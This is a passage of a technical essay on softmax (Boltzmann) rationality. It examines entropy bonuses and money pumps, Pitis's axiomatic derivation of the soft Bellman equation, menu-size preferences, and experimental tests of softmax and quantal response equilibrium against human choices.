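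An entropy bonus shrinks as the risk shrinks, but it still violates dominance. At β = 1, a 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of nothing is worth 0.9 + 0.325 = 1.225, more than a sure payoff of 1. A higher β changes which gambles violate dominance but doesn't remove the problem. As the probability of a loss approaches zero, entropy shrinks more slowly than the expected loss, so a small enough risk is always attractive. With a negative weight on entropy, the agent instead refuses a small enough chance of something better.

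Diecidue and colleagues describe casino visitors who behave in a similar way, betting the same stake on odd and on even in roulette. They get their money back unless the ball lands on zero, when they lose both stakes. The bet can never make money, but it makes sense for someone who pays for the pleasure of gambling. An agent with an entropy bonus and β = 1 per pound would also place this bet for stakes up to about £2.30 each.

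There can be good reasons to treat risky options differently from safe ones. Diecidue and colleagues mention the cost of drawing up a contract for a risky deal and the trouble of planning around small, uncertain gains. Both reasons make risk less attractive, whereas an entropy bonus makes it more attractive. They also have no obvious connection with Shannon's formula. A contract costs about the same to draw up whether the chance of a payout is 10% or 50%, although the entropy differs.

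The usual test of whether preferences are exploitable is the money pump, a series of trades that the agent willingly pays for and that returns it to where it started. An agent that always ranks lotteries by expected utility plus entropy cannot be exploited this way, because its preferences are transitive. It becomes vulnerable if it also refuses any gamble that is plainly worse than the alternative, behaviour that Diecidue and colleagues consider plausible in people.

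Suppose this agent has β = 1 and holds a sure payoff of 1. It pays 0.05 to swap this for a 20% chance of 3, which it values at 1.10. It pays another 0.05 to swap that for a 90% chance of 1, which it values at 1.225. It then notices that a sure payoff of 1 is plainly better than a 90% chance of 1, and pays 0.05 to swap back. It now holds what it started with, has lost 0.15, and can repeat the cycle.

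The entropy bonus can be expensive even without a money pump. An agent with a single option worth 1 would pay up to 3.63 to add a hundred worthless options to its menu, and would then choose the good option less than 3% of the time. By its own measure the agent has lost nothing, so whether the seller has exploited it depends on whether the entropy bonus represents a real benefit.

The same question arises without a seller. Suppose an agent with β = 1 can take a payoff of 1, take a payoff of 0, or wait and face the same choice one step later, with a discount factor of 0.9. An expected-utility maximiser takes the 1 immediately. The soft Bellman equation gives this choice a value of 2.74, because each round of waiting adds another entropy bonus. The agent waits with probability 0.76 at each step, and its expected discounted payoff is 0.56. Without discounting, the equation has no finite solution.

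In Rust's random utility model, waiting is sensible because the agent sees new shocks at every step and may hold out for a good one. If nothing new arrives between steps, the agent gives up 0.44 of its payoff for the chance to randomise again.

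## Deriving the entropy-regularised policy from axioms

Pitis accepts that an entropy bonus violates the independence axiom if the axiom covers every kind of randomness. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* therefore applies the axiom only to randomness from the environment, and uses separate axioms for the agent's own choices. Together, the axioms lead to the softmax policy, the entropy bonus and the soft Bellman equation.

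### Chance and choice

An MDP contains both kinds of randomness. At a chance node the environment picks the next state, and at a choice node the agent picks an action. Suppose an agent with β = 1 chooses between payoffs of 1 and 0 and takes the higher one 73% of the time. A machine that drew a payoff with the same probabilities would produce the same distribution of outcomes. Under Pitis's theory, the machine's draw is worth its expected payoff, 0.731, while the agent's choice is worth 1.313.

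The difference of 0.582 is the policy's entropy. Pitis calls it the option premium, the value of choosing instead of having an outcome imposed. An agent that chooses for itself can still deviate, for instance if its estimates change, so it should like choosing at least as much as a lottery with the same probabilities.

Pitis keeps this premium outside the independence axiom by applying the axiom only to base prospects. A base prospect (s, Π) consists of a starting state s and a deterministic plan Π, which fixes one action for every possible history, so all its randomness comes from the environment. A lottery over base prospects draws a whole plan before the agent starts. A softmax policy is not a base prospect, so the axioms of expected utility do not determine its value. In *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Pitis had applied the same axioms to random policies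 as well.

### The axioms

Write p ≻ q if the agent strictly prefers p to q. The first axiom applies the conditions of expected utility to lotteries p, q and r over base prospects. In symbols, with weak order split into its first two parts:

- **Asymmetry.** If p ≻ q, then not q ≻ p.
- **Negative transitivity.** If neither p ≻ q nor q ≻ r, then not p ≻ r.
- **Independence.** If p ≻ q, then αp + (1 − α)r ≻ αq + (1 − α)r for every α above 0 and up to 1.
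- **Continuity.** If p ≻ q ≻ r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q, and another is worse.

There is then a utility V such that p ≻ q exactly when E_p[V] > E_q[V]. These preferences include comparisons between plans that start in different states, which no agent inside an MDP has to make. Pitis defends such comparisons in the 2019 paper by imagining a choice behind a veil of ignorance, like that of a designer choosing an agent's initial internal state.

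The second axiom is dynamic consistency. Let aΠ be the plan that takes action a and then follows Π. For any two continuations Π and Ω,

(s, aΠ) ≻ (s, aΩ) exactly when E[V(s′, Π)] > E[V(s′, Ω)],

where s′ is the state that follows a. The agent therefore ranks continuations in the same way just before and just after it acts. Since both rankings obey expected utility, their utility scales can differ only in their zero and unit. This gives two numbers for each state and action, R(s,a) and γ(s,a), such that

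V(s, aΠ) = R(s,a) + γ(s,a)E[V(s′, Π)].

This is a Bellman equation whose rewards and discount factors come from preferences. The discount factor may differ between actions and can exceed 1, as with an investment that multiplies later payoffs.

The equation covers only deterministic continuations, but a softmax agent will randomise again at later states. Pitis therefore assumes that the same relation holds when the next state is a choice node:

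Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + γ(s,a)E[V(s′)].

Suppose a coin toss leads either to nothing or to a room where the agent will choose between payoffs of 1 and 0. If the room is worth 1.313, this assumption makes the toss worth half as much, about 0.66. The first two axioms do not imply that figure, because the agent will randomise inside the room. The assumption is natural, since the toss itself is pure chance, but it is an additional premise.

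The remaining axioms apply to choice nodes. Let q be the list of action values at a state, π_a the probability of action a, and V(B) the value of a menu B.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Policy IIA | The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values | π_a/π_b = ψ(q_a − q_b) |
| Value IIA | An action's probability depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it | π_a = g(V(B) − V(B∖{a})) |
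| Policy monotonicity | A better action is more likely | If q_a > q_b, then π_a > π_b |
| Value monotonicity | Improving actions never makes the menu worse | If q′_a ≥ q_a for every a, then V(q′) ≥ V(q) |

The functions ψ and g must be the same for every menu, whatever its size. Pitis treats a missing action as one whose value is minus infinity. A menu with a single action has the same value as that action.

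Value monotonicity alone rules out using expected payoff as the value of a softmax agent's menu. With options worth 2, 1 and 0 and β = 1, the expected payoff is 1.575. Raising the worst option from 0 to 0.1 lowers the expected payoff to 1.570, because the agent then takes that option more often.

Value IIA is new, and Pitis motivates it by appeal to coherence. Under softmax, removing an action with probability π_a multiplies all the other probabilities by 1/(1 − π_a), so two removals with the same π_a have the same effect on those probabilities. Value IIA requires them to have the same effect on value too.

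### From Value IIA to the entropy bonus

When there are at least three actions, Policy IIA and policy monotonicity imply that the policy is softmax, by the functional equation for ψ. The rest of the proof derives the value of a menu.

Let f(p) be the amount by which a menu's value falls when we remove an action with choice probability p. Value IIA and the monotonicity axioms ensure that this loss depends only on p and never falls as p rises. Removing an action with zero probability does not change the menu's value, so f(0) = 0.

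A menu of two actions is worth the value of either one plus whatever the other adds:

V = q₁ + f(π₂) = q₂ + f(π₁).

Hence f(π₁) − f(π₂) = q₁ − q₂, which under softmax is (1/β) log(π₁/π₂). With p for π₁ and 1 − p for π₂, this becomes

f(p) − f(1 − p) = (1/β) log(p/(1 − p)).

Many functions satisfy this equation. For example, an agent could choose by softmax but assign each pair of options the value of the better one. Removing the better option would lower the pair's value by the gap between the two, and removing the worse one would leave it unchanged, so the difference between the two losses would again be q₁ − q₂.

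A third action narrows the possibilities. Start with action 1 and add the others in either order. The final menu is the same, so the values added must have the same total:

f(π₂/(1 − π₃)) + f(π₃) = f(π₃/(1 − π₂)) + f(π₂).

The fractions are the probabilities of actions 2 and 3 when each is alone with action 1. The only function that satisfies both equations and the other conditions is

f(p) = −(1/β) log(1 − p).

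The table checks this for options worth 2, 1 and 0 at β = 1, starting with the option worth 2.

| Order of adding | Probability and value added, first | Probability and value added, second | Value of the full menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth 1, then worth 0 | 27%, 0.3133 | 9%, 0.0943 | 2.4076 |
| Worth 0, then worth 1 | 12%, 0.1269 | 24%, 0.2807 | 2.4076 |

To show that no other function works, let h(p) = f(p) + (1/β) log(1 − p), the gap between f and the proposed solution. The logarithms cancel from both equations, leaving

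h(p) = h(1 − p) and h(p/(1 − t)) + h(t) = h(t/(1 − p)) + h(p).

Since f never falls, h can only jump upwards. But by symmetry, an upward jump at p would imply a downward jump at 1 − p, so h has no jumps. Also, h(0) = 0.

Let M be the highest value of h, and suppose that M is above zero and occurs at p₀. Setting t = p₀ and p = p₀(1 − p₀) in the second equation makes the left side 2M. Neither term on the right can exceed M, so both equal M, and h(p₀(1 − p₀)) = M. Repeating the step shows that h also equals M at a sequence of probabilities that falls towards zero (0.25, 0.19, 0.15, ... when p₀ = 0.5). Because h is continuous and h(0) = 0, M must be zero, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument applies to the lowest value, so h is zero everywhere.

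The value of a menu of any size follows by adding its actions one at a time. When action k joins, its probability is π_k/(π₁ + … + π_k), so it adds

(1/β)[log(π₁ + … + π_k) − log(π₁ + … + π_{k−1})].

In the total, each intermediate logarithm appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Only the first and the last remain, and the last is log 1 = 0. The menu is therefore worth

V = q₁ − (1/β) log π₁ = (1/β) log Σ exp(βq_a),

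which for a softmax policy equals Σ π_a q_a + (1/β)H(π). The entropy bonus thus appears without any assumption that the agent maximises a sum of value and something else. Putting V into the extended Bellman relation gives the soft Bellman equation. The theorem also holds in reverse, since any softmax agent that values states this way satisfies the axioms for choice nodes.

### An equivalent condition

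Pitis shows that, given the other assumptions, one can replace Value IIA and value monotonicity with marginal consistency:

∂V/∂q_a = π_a.

If the agent takes an option 24% of the time, raising that option's value by 0.01 raises the value of the menu by about 0.0024. Removing the option altogether is equivalent to lowering its value to minus infinity, and the small losses along the way add up to −(1/β) log(1 − π_a), as before.

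Marginal consistency is easier to accept than Value IIA, but it is not specific to softmax. *Fenchel-Young Estimators of Perturbed Utility Models* (2026) derives the same relation for perturbed utility models in general, so sparsemax satisfies it too. Marginal consistency leads to Shannon entropy only when combined with Policy IIA.

Pitis illustrates the role of Policy IIA with the Tsallis family,

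H_m(π) = (1 − Σ π_a^m)/(m − 1),

which approaches Shannon entropy as m approaches 1 and gives sparsemax at m = 2. In Pitis's numerical test, only Shannon entropy kept the odds between two fixed options constant. When m is above 1, the log-odds grow without limit as either option approaches zero probability, so sparsemax is not a slight variation on softmax. This is an illustration and not a separate argument, because Policy IIA has already fixed the policy in the first step of the proof.

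### Two consequences for reinforcement learning

The entropy bonus costs reward. Write α for 1/β, the weight on entropy, and take two weights α₁ < α₂. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected rewards of the corresponding optimal policies, and H₁ and H₂ their total discounted entropies. Each policy is the best one for its own weight, so

J₁ + α₁H₁ ≥ J₂ + α₁H₂ and J₂ + α₂H₂ ≥ J₁ + α₂H₁.

Adding these gives (α₂ − α₁)(H₂ − H₁) ≥ 0, so H₂ is at least H₁. The first inequality then gives J₁ − J₂ ≥ α₁(H₂ − H₁) ≥ 0. A higher β therefore never reduces the reward. The proof also works for other convex regularisers. Pitis also bounds the reward a softmax agent can lose relative to a perfect maximiser. With n actions and discount factors of at most γ, the loss is at most log n/(β(1 − γ)). For three actions, γ = 0.9 and β = 10, the bound is 1.10.

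The other consequence arises when discount factors can exceed 1. In Pitis's example, an agent faces the same two actions at every step. The safe action has a reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.5, and the risky one a reward of −25 and a discount factor of 2. A perfect maximiser always takes the safe action and gets a total of 20. A softmax agent sometimes takes the risky action, which doubles the weight of everything that follows, including entropy bonuses. If β is below (1/5) log(27/4), or about 0.382, the soft Bellman equation has no finite solution. At the threshold, the agent takes the risky action a third of the time, so its average discount factor is ⅔ × 0.5 + ⅓ × 2 = 1, and later values are no longer discounted on average.

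Pitis resolves this with horizon continuity, an axiom from the 2019 paper that requires the far future to eventually stop mattering under every policy. Together with a technical condition on the values of the states, it guarantees a unique solution for every positive β. It does this by excluding problems like the example, where an agent that always took the risky action would care more and more about later steps. A perfect maximiser has no difficulty with the example, so a designer who uses a softmax agent has to accept a restriction that a maximiser doesn't need.

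### Is Value IIA only a matter of coherence?

Pitis calls Value IIA a strong assumption on which the theorem relies heavily. It can look innocuous when stated in terms of probabilities, so comparing two menus helps. Suppose a diner with β = 1 orders fish 60% of the time at each of two restaurants. At the first, the only alternative is slightly worse. At the second, there are two alternatives, both much worse, and she orders each 20% of the time. Then both restaurants stop serving fish.

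| | One alternative | Two alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Value of fish and of the other dishes | 0.41; 0 | 1.10; 0, 0 |
| Loss in the value of the best dish | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Loss in expected payoff | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Loss in log-sum-exp | 0.92 | 0.92 |

By either ordinary measure, she loses more than twice as much at the second restaurant. Value IIA requires the two losses to be equal, and log-sum-exp makes them equal by adding an entropy bonus of 0.69 because she still has two dishes to choose between. Anyone who doubts that a choice between two equally mediocre dishes is worth that much will also doubt the axiom.

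The coherence argument does not remove the doubt. The two closures have the same proportional effect on her remaining choices, but her loss depends on how good those choices are. Pitis points out that without some such condition, the axioms would leave the policy and the value of a menu unconnected. This shows that some link between the two is needed, but not that it must be this one.

Duplicates illustrate the size of the bonus, since ten copies of an option are worth (log 10)/β more than one. At β = 1, an agent choosing between a sure payoff of 2 and a menu of ten identical options, each worth 0, picks the menu 58% of the time. The duplicate-option objection to IIA concerned how often an agent chooses each option, but duplicates also affect which situations it seeks out.

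### Flexibility without uncertainty

The option premium is based on the premise that choosing has value. Pitis cites Kreps's *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), which studies people who choose a menu now and an item from it later. They consider a menu at least as good as any part of it, and may strictly prefer two menus combined to either one alone.

The usual explanation for valuing flexibility is uncertainty about future tastes. *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice* (Ahn and Sarver, 2013) characterises people who correctly anticipate this uncertainty, so that their choice of menu fits their later, apparently random choices from it. Suppose a woman books a restaurant before she knows whether she will want fish or steak. On half of all evenings fish is worth 1 to her and steak 0, and on the other half the values are reversed. A restaurant that serves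 only one of the dishes is worth 0.5 to her on average, and one that serves both is worth 1. A second, identical fish dish would add nothing, and neither would steak if she already knew she would want fish.

An entropy bonus differs in both cases because it rewards duplicate options and choices whose outcomes are already known. The woman doesn't need a bonus either. If an MDP includes her mood in the state, the ordinary Bellman equation takes the value of the best dish for each mood and averages over moods, which gives 1 for the restaurant with both dishes. The equation already counts the flexibility that comes from known uncertainty, so an option premium has nothing left to measure in a fully known MDP.

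Pitis considers agents that keep learning and so may revise their estimates before they act. Such an agent benefits from keeping its options open, but the benefit depends on how much its estimates might change, and nothing links that amount to the entropy of its current policy. Rust's model links the two by assuming Gumbel shocks, which the agent sees before it chooses.

The soft Bellman equation can even assign a higher value to giving up flexibility than to keeping it. Suppose an agent with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 will receive one of two prizes in ten steps, each worth 1 on arrival. It can pick the prize now or wait until the prizes arrive, as an agent that valued the ability to adapt would prefer to do. Picking now is worth 0.35 + 0.69 = 1.04, because the agent gets the entropy bonus immediately. Waiting is worth only 0.35 × 1.69 = 0.59, because discounting shrinks the bonus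 along with the prize.

Fudenberg and Strzalecki (2015), in *Dynamic Logit with Choice Aversion*, prove that this preference for early decisions holds generally in the standard economic version of the model. They contrast this version with a model in which the shocks affect only what the agent consumes. Agents in that model also like larger menus, but never prefer to choose early.

### What choices leave open about menus

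An observer who sees only choices from single menus can't tell whether the agent likes having options. Fudenberg and colleagues make this point about perturbed utility in general, and Fudenberg and Strzalecki work it out for softmax. They add a choice-aversion parameter κ, which penalises large menus. With β included, a menu of n options is worth

(1/β)(log Σ exp(βq_a) − κ log n).

The penalty is the same whichever option the agent takes, so choices from the menu follow softmax for every κ. Only decisions about which menu to face depend on κ. The table uses the earlier example of an agent with β = 1 that can take a sure payoff of 1 or enter a room with payoffs of 1 and 0.

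| κ | Value of the room | Probability of entering | Probability of taking the 1 once inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.313 | 58% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.967 | 49% | 73% |
| 1 | 0.620 | 41% | 73% |
| 2 | −0.073 | 25% | 73% |

At κ = 0, this is the soft Bellman equation, and the agent always prefers having an extra option. At κ = 1, the penalty turns the entropy bonus into the cost of precision that Mattsson and Weibull describe. The agent then wants an extra option only if it would choose that option more often than under an even split, and ten copies of an option are worth the same as one.

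Fudenberg and Strzalecki show how one could infer κ from a magazine reader's decisions. A subscriber gets every issue, while someone without a subscription decides each time whether to buy. Leaving price aside, a reader who would skip an issue with probability p subscribes more often than not if κ log 2 is greater than −log(1 − p). The right-hand side is Pitis's f(p) at β = 1, the value of being able to skip. For a reader who would skip 20% of issues, κ has to be above 0.32, and for one who would skip 40%, it has to be above 0.74.

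Pitis's axioms exclude every κ except 0. At κ = 1, removing an option that the agent takes half the time doesn't change the value of a two-option menu but lowers the value of a three-option menu by 0.29, which violates Value IIA. Pitis makes the same objection to mellowmax, a rule in reinforcement learning that averages the exponentials instead of adding them. Mellowmax leads to a softmax policy but gives the menu a different value.

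On a menu of fixed size, though, marginal consistency holds for every κ, because κ log n doesn't change when an option improves. That version of the theorem excludes the penalty by treating a missing option as an infinitely bad one. The penalty differs between the two, because only the infinitely bad option counts towards n. They are equivalent for an agent that ignores hopeless options without effort, but not for one that has to look at each option before rejecting it.

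Fudenberg and Strzalecki derive the standard case another way, using the axiom of aggregate recursivity. It requires the agent to favour menu A over menu B today exactly when it would pick from A more often than from B if offered all the options on both menus tomorrow. Average recursivity, which leads to κ = 1, instead compares the menus' average choice probability per option. Suppose A has one option worth 1, B has ten options worth 0 each, and β = 1. From the combined menu, the agent picks something from B 79% of the time, so aggregate recursivity makes it favour B. It picks the option in A 21% of the time and each option in B about 8% of the time, so average recursivity makes it favour A.

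Fudenberg and Strzalecki's axioms involve only observable choices, unlike Value IIA, which refers directly to the value of a menu. But their theorem covers only a finite number of periods and leaves out random changes of state, which Pitis's theorem includes.

Neither κ = 0 nor κ = 1 is obviously more rational. Fudenberg and Strzalecki write that they would sometimes prefer one great option to a menu that also includes several awful ones, because choosing takes effort and they may make mistakes. They knew of no evidence on how common it is to prefer larger or smaller menus, or earlier or later decisions.

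### Why the agent should randomise at all

Pitis offers the axioms for choice nodes as prescriptions for designing an agent, so it matters which of them requires randomness. A perfect maximiser satisfies Value IIA except when options tie, since it always takes the one option whose removal would reduce the value available to it. Policy monotonicity excludes a perfect maximiser. With options worth 2, 1 and 0, the axiom requires the agent to take the option worth 1 more often than the option worth 0, so it must sometimes take the option worth 1 even though the option worth 2 is available.

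Pitis calls the requirement that a better option be strictly more likely than a worse one a minimal rationality condition. That description would fit the weaker requirement that a better option be at least as likely as a worse one, which a perfect maximiser meets. The strict version suits describing people, who make mistakes but tend to avoid the worst ones. As advice to an agent that knows its options' values and can choose precisely, it assumes that the agent should randomise, which a case for randomising would have to show.

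Pitis replies that choosing between the soft and the ordinary Bellman equation is a design decision about whether the agent should value its own ability to choose. The theorem derives softmax and the entropy bonus from Policy and Value IIA, so the strength of this justification depends on how compelling those axioms are. Pitis acknowledges that they don't explain why choice is valuable.

One explanation that Pitis considers promising starts from an agent that maximises perfectly but has noisy value estimates. Repeatedly taking the maximum of such estimates may produce roughly Gumbel errors, and independent Gumbel errors would give softmax choices and a log-sum-exp value. Making this exact would require justifying the noise and tracing how it passes through the Bellman equation. Another difficulty is that, if the noise consists of errors rather than real changes in value, the agent would overestimate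 its payoff by the amount of the entropy bonus. Choosing between payoffs of 1 and 0, for example, it would expect 1.313 on average from whichever option looked best but would receive only 0.731.

Pitis also leaves open whether applying IIA at each state implies IIA for whole trajectories, so that the odds between two trajectories never depend on which others are available. It does not when rewards are discounted. Suppose an agent with β = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 can take a prize worth 0 directly or enter a room that contains another prize worth 0. It takes each prize half the time. If the room gains a second prize worth 0, the odds of the room's original prize against the direct one fall from 1 to 0.93. The entropy bonus for the extra choice makes the agent more likely to enter the room, but discounting shrinks the bonus, so the increase is too small to keep the odds constant.

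The axioms also leave the value of β open. It must be the same in every state, because the same choice rule applies everywhere, but it can be any positive number. A designer who accepts every axiom can therefore set β so high that the agent almost always takes the best option. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the optimal policy depends only on the ratio of the learned reward's scale to the weight on the penalty for departing from the original model, so Pitis points out that engineers who tune both could tune just one.

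## How well the model describes human choice

Even if no argument shows that an agent must randomise, softmax might describe people accurately. People certainly make mistakes that a perfect maximiser would not. Breitmoser cites experiments on risk, simple games and the sharing of money in which subjects sometimes pick an option that is clearly worse than another. It is less certain that such mistakes follow the softmax pattern, and that one β fits them all.

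### Testing the axioms on single decisions

Breitmoser compares each of the four conditions from which he derives softmax with published experiments.

| Change that should make no difference | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Adding the same amount to every value | Behaviour in experiments hardly depends on subjects' income or wealth |
| Adding or removing other options (IIA) | Similar options shift the odds, but most experiments avoid them |
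| An option's label or position | Order, round numbers and leading digits all affect choice |
| The values of third options | Choices become noisier when the range of values is wider |

The failures in the third row also occur outside the laboratory. The order of names on a ballot affects election results, and the order of a list affects which economics papers people read and cite. An observer who uses plain softmax to infer preferences will overestimate the value of options that people chose more often because of their position.

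The evidence for the fourth row comes partly from experiments with different stakes. If someone chooses £2 over £1 73% of the time, their β is 1 per pound, and with the same β they should choose £20 over £10 all but once in about 22,000 choices. But Breitmoser reviewed studies of bargaining, trust and giving, and found that behaviour barely changes with the amounts at stake. If this person still chose the larger prize 73% of the time, their β would have fallen to 0.1 per pound. Recordings from nerve cells suggest a mechanism. Cells that encode value fire at their baseline rate for the lowest value in the current range and at their peak rate for the highest, so the same difference in value changes their firing rate less when the range is wide.

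Nathaniel Wilcox's contextual logit scales utilities to their range. Breitmoser reports that it fits choices well across tasks and recommends it over plain softmax for applied work. In a laboratory, the prizes on offer determine the range, but elsewhere an observer has to guess which outcomes the person has in mind.

Breitmoser concludes that IIA is a reasonable assumption for most economic experiments. The evidence for this is weak because experimenters usually leave out redundant options to keep their results easy to interpret, and an experiment without similar options can't show how people treat them. Softmax failed when Bobu and colleagues tested it on similar routes.

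### Decoys and compromises

In the similarity effect, a new option draws choices disproportionately from the options it resembles. In the 1980s, marketing researchers reported two effects that don't follow this pattern. The first is the attraction effect. Suppose half of all tenants prefer a cheap, small flat and half an expensive, large one. An agent then adds a third flat that costs as much as the large one but is slightly smaller. Hardly anyone wants the third flat, but it makes the large one look like a good deal, and the large flat's share rises above 50%. In the second, the compromise effect, adding an extreme option, such as a very expensive camera, makes a mid-priced camera more popular relative to the cheapest one.

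The compromise effect violates independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) because adding a new option changes the odds between two existing ones. The attraction effect is harder to explain because adding an option raises the share of an existing one. No random utility model allows this if the values stay fixed, so nested logit can explain the red-bus/blue-bus problem but not the attraction effect. A model with costly information can explain it, but only if the new option changes which information is worth acquiring.

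### Randomising on purpose

In Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, a large majority of subjects gave inconsistent answers to the same question, both when it was repeated after other questions and when they knew it would be asked three times in a row. Forgetting can't explain the inconsistency in the second case, and tastes are unlikely to change within a minute.

The inconsistency alone is not evidence against softmax. Someone who independently picks lottery A with probability two-thirds each time will give a mixed set of three answers 67% of the time. But a person who is hedging has no reason to make the answers independent. If the experimenter pays out on one answer drawn at random, choosing A twice and B once gives exactly a two-thirds chance of A. Someone who wanted that chance could choose this split every time, whereas independent choices produce it only 44% of the time. The pattern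 of answers within each set is therefore more informative than the overall frequency of A, which is all that an estimate of β uses.

### Quantal response equilibrium

In a game, the value of an action depends on what other people do, and they make mistakes too. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey defined quantal response equilibrium in 1995 to account for this. In its usual form, each player follows softmax over expected payoffs, calculated from the other players' actual choice probabilities, including their mistakes. As β goes to infinity, the players' behaviour approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which everyone responds perfectly to everyone else.

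Suppose Ann and Bob each choose heads or tails. Ann wins £4 if both choose heads and £1 if both choose tails. Bob wins £1 if their choices differ. Let p be Ann's probability of heads and q Bob's. Heads is worth 4q to Ann and tails 1 − q, while heads is worth 1 − p to Bob and tails p. In equilibrium, both of these equations must hold:

p / (1 − p) = exp(β(5q − 1)) and q / (1 − q) = exp(β(1 − 2p)).

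| β | Ann chooses heads | Bob chooses heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 72% | 39% |
| 3 | 68% | 25% |
| 10 | 57% | 21% |
| Infinity (Nash) | 50% | 20% |

In the Nash equilibrium, Ann chooses heads half the time however large her prize for it is, because her probabilities only have to keep Bob indifferent between heads and tails. Noisy players behave more intuitively, with Ann choosing heads more than half the time because of the £4 prize. Bob avoids heads, but not often enough to make tails as good a choice for her.

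Researchers have used quantal response equilibrium to explain behaviour in auctions, bargaining and coordination games, which it often fits much better than Nash equilibrium does. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, question how much evidence a good fit provides for the theory. The general definition allows any random payoff shocks that average zero, not just Gumbel shocks. They prove that, without further restrictions on the shocks, the theory can fit any distribution of behaviour in any single game.

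The proof in the working-paper version, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), constructs suitable shocks. Suppose Bob chooses heads 39% of the time, which makes heads worth 0.95 more to Ann than tails, but she chooses tails 90% of the time. The model can reproduce her choices if heads gets no shock and tails gets a shock of +1 with probability 90% and −9 with probability 10%. This shock averages zero, and it makes tails worth more than heads exactly 90% of the time.

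Requiring both actions to have the same distribution of shocks doesn't help if the shocks can be correlated. For example, the shock for heads could be drawn uniformly between −5 and 5, and the shock for tails could be that number plus 1, minus 10 if the result exceeds 5. Both shocks are then uniform between −5 and 5, but the shock for tails is higher by 1 in 90% of draws, so Ann again chooses tails 90% of the time.

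The theory becomes testable if each player's shocks are independent and identically distributed across actions. Players are then always more likely to choose the action with the higher expected payoff. In this game, Ann must choose heads more than half the time, and Bob must choose it between 20% and 50% of the time. If we plot the two probabilities on a square, only 15% of its area is compatible with the theory. Softmax allows only a single curve within that area, with one point for each β.

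Haile and colleagues also recommend tests that restrict how the noise can vary across related games. For example, if β = 1 fits the first game, it can be held fixed when the experimenter raises Ann's prize for heads from £4 to £9. Softmax then has no free parameters and predicts that Ann will choose heads 89% of the time and Bob 31%.

Softmax has failed some of these stricter tests. Haile and colleagues cite an experiment on a game like Ann and Bob's, in which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2003) rejected independent, identically distributed shocks but fit the data by adding risk aversion. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000) needed a separate β for each player. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer, in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies*, let players differ both in β and in their beliefs about other people's β. Such additions are plausible, but each one makes a good fit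 easier to achieve, and therefore less informative.

### A test on 2,416 games

A large set of games gives a better test, because a model can be fitted to some of the games and tested on the rest. In *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning*, Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2025) generated 2,416 two-player games with two actions per player. They collected 93,460 choices from 4,673 people in the United States, who each played 20 games against changing opponents and saw no results until the end.

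Each model was scored on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and a neural network trained to predict the choices directly from the payoffs gets 100%. Nash equilibrium scored 22%. The table shows the scores of three softmax models, both with one β for every game and with a β that a neural network sets according to the payoffs. The figures for quantal response equilibrium come from the preprint (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2024).

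| Model | One β | β depends on the game |
|---|---|---|
| Quantal response equilibrium | 76.5% | 80% |
| Quantal response equilibrium with risk aversion | 78% | 86% |
| Softmax against an opponent assumed to choose at random, with risk aversion | 82% | 91% |

A single β provides most of the improvement over guessing. The third model beats the other two even though its players think very little about their opponents, so the equilibrium assumption seems less accurate than the softmax response. The best model, in which β, beliefs about the opponent's noise, and depth of reasoning all depend on the game, scores 97%.

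The model describes choices better when β varies between games, which suggests that some games are harder than others. If the better of two actions is worth 1 more, the model predicts that people choose it 88% of the time in an easy game with β = 2 and 62% of the time in a hard game with β = 0.5. With a constant β of 1, it predicts 73% for both.

To check whether β reflects difficulty, Zhu and colleagues built an index of complexity from features of the payoffs, such as how many steps of reasoning a game requires. They then tested the index on 500 new games with 1,008 new participants. People took longer over games the index rated more complex (a correlation of 0.23) and were less sure of their choices (0.24). These correlations are modest but support the view that β reflects difficulty.

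Some of what looks like difficulty may be generosity. In the preprint, the features explain about a third of the variation in the estimated β. The feature with the largest coefficient is how far the player's highest possible payoff exceeds the opponent's. A player with that advantage may give up money out of generosity, which would look like noise in a model that assumes players are selfish.

The study is also a weak test of the exponential form. With only two actions, some positive β fits any frequency above 50% for the better one, so a model whose β can vary by game could do about as well with Thurstone's normal curve. Each person played a given game only once, so the data can't show whether people would repeat their mistakes.

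### Mistakes that persist

People often do repeat their mistakes. Suppose a woman can walk to work by several routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If an observer already knows her reward function and β, the softmax prediction for the fifth day is the same as for the first, because her choice depends only on the current state. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, instead apply the exponential rule to whole policies:

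P(π) ∝ exp(βJ(π)),

where J(π) is the total discounted reward that policy π can expect. The person draws a policy once and keeps it, so her past choices help to predict her future ones. In random coefficients logit, a tired person makes more mistakes in every decision, but in this model a person makes the same mistake again.

The prediction also depends on how the observer weights policies before considering reward. Laidlaw and Dragan give more weight to policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state. Suppose there are only two routes, A and B, always taking B is worth 1 more in total than always taking A, and β = 1. With their weighting, the predicted probability that the woman takes A is 33% on the first day, 79% after she has taken it once, and 95% after four times.

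On recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together, ordinary softmax predicted the next action no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchen layouts tested. The policy model was nearly as accurate as a network trained on recordings of other people, although it used no human data except the player's earlier actions in the same three-minute game. In simulations, an artificial partner trained with the policy model cooperated better than one trained with ordinary softmax.

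Two details make the failure of ordinary softmax less dramatic. Most recorded actions were standing still, and when Laidlaw and Dragan excluded these, softmax predicted better, though still worse than the policy model. They also didn't fit β to the players, but set it to 10 for both models because any more randomness left the simulated players earning almost nothing. A fitted β might have improved softmax's predictions, but they still wouldn't have adapted to a player's habits.

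### Mistakes from limited search

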